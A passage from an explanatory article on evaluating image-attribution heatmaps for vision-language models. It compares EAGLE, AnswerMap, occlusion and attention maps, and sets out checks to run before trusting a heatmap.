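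EAGLE leads partly because it searches for the same properties that the tests measure. Its sufficiency term is what an insertion test measures, and its necessity term is what a deletion test measures. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, searching for sufficiency alone gave scores of 0.698 for insertion and 0.525 for deletion, while searching for necessity alone gave 0.618 and 0.461. Using both gave 0.701 and 0.460. It is reasonable to search directly for the regions a user wants to find, but these scores do not show that the ranking would hold with a different way of removing regions. Erasing whole objects with an image editor would be a more independent test.

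The search can also explain particular mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard in one photograph, and EAGLE traced the answer to a surfboard. The paper tests each such explanation by removing the suspected region and checking whether the model's answer becomes correct.

### AnswerMap's rows and columns

*AnswerMap* needs far fewer runs. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time and asks whether the thing in the user's query is present. The value of a cell is

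M(i, j) = p_row(i) · p_column(j)

where each p is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Multiplying every row by every column in this way is called an outer product. It fills a grid of 64 cells after 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion, including one for the intact image.

The shortcut can produce false bright spots. Suppose a picture has one bird at the top left and another at the bottom right. Each row and column that contains a bird might give "yes" a probability of 0.9. The four cells where they cross then each score 0.81, although two of them contain no bird.

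The table extends the earlier deletion results for attention to other maps. It shows how many previously correct answers changed in Qwen3-VL-4B when the researchers covered the eight highest-ranked cells. TextVQA asks about text in photographs, and GQA asks about objects and their relations. Gradient relevance is the method of Chefer and colleagues.

| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53% | 22% |
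| Occlusion | 49% | 18% |
| Gradient relevance | 37% | 17% |
| Token Activation Map | 33% | 9% |
| Attention, best layer | 19% | 3% |
| Attention rollout | 10% | 3% |
| Random region | 8% | 5% |

AnswerMap is optimised less directly for this test than EAGLE is for insertion and deletion. It looks for bands that are sufficient to recognise something, while the test measures whether cells are necessary for an answer. However, its lead over occlusion is small, and only 0.4 percentage points in InternVL3.5-8B (50.4 against 50.0 percent). Occlusion is also at a disadvantage because it tests one cell at a time, while the deletion test removes eight together.

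As in the test by Zhu and colleagues, the map may also succeed mainly because it highlights what the question is about. Covering the regions highlighted in a different VLM's AnswerMap would help check this.

*AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as guaranteed by construction. This is true of the bright spot's location, because each band gets the same question and only the picture differs, but the model may be able to give the original answer without seeing the picture. The brightest value in the map identified such cases about as well as guessing (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

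### Checks before trusting a heatmap

A user should first ask the question again with a blank image or no image. If the answer and its probability stay the same, the answer does not depend on the image, so a heatmap cannot show which part caused it. For a description, the user can keep the original words fixed and measure how much less likely each one becomes without the image. This also shows which words are worth explaining.

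The next step is to draw the map from several ranges of layers, and from both selected heads and the average of all heads. If the brightest object changes with these settings, the ranking of objects depends on a choice the user has to justify. The user should choose the layers and heads using other images, since someone who tries enough settings on one image will probably find a map that looks right.

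The user should then cover the brightest region and compare the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drops for random regions of the same size and shape. With 20 random regions, the brightest region of a map unrelated to the answer would have about a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest drop. Repeating the test with a blur instead of a grey patch would show whether the result depends on the fill. If two regions could provide the same evidence, the user should also cover them together.

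These checks are quick for a short answer. In *AnswerMap*'s timings for Qwen3-VL-4B, a complete occlusion map took 65 runs and 1.8 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.07 seconds for an attention map. A user who can wait two seconds could therefore measure the effect of covering each part of the image instead of guessing it from attention. The same number of runs is enough for a whole description, because each run with the original text gives the probability of every word in that text.
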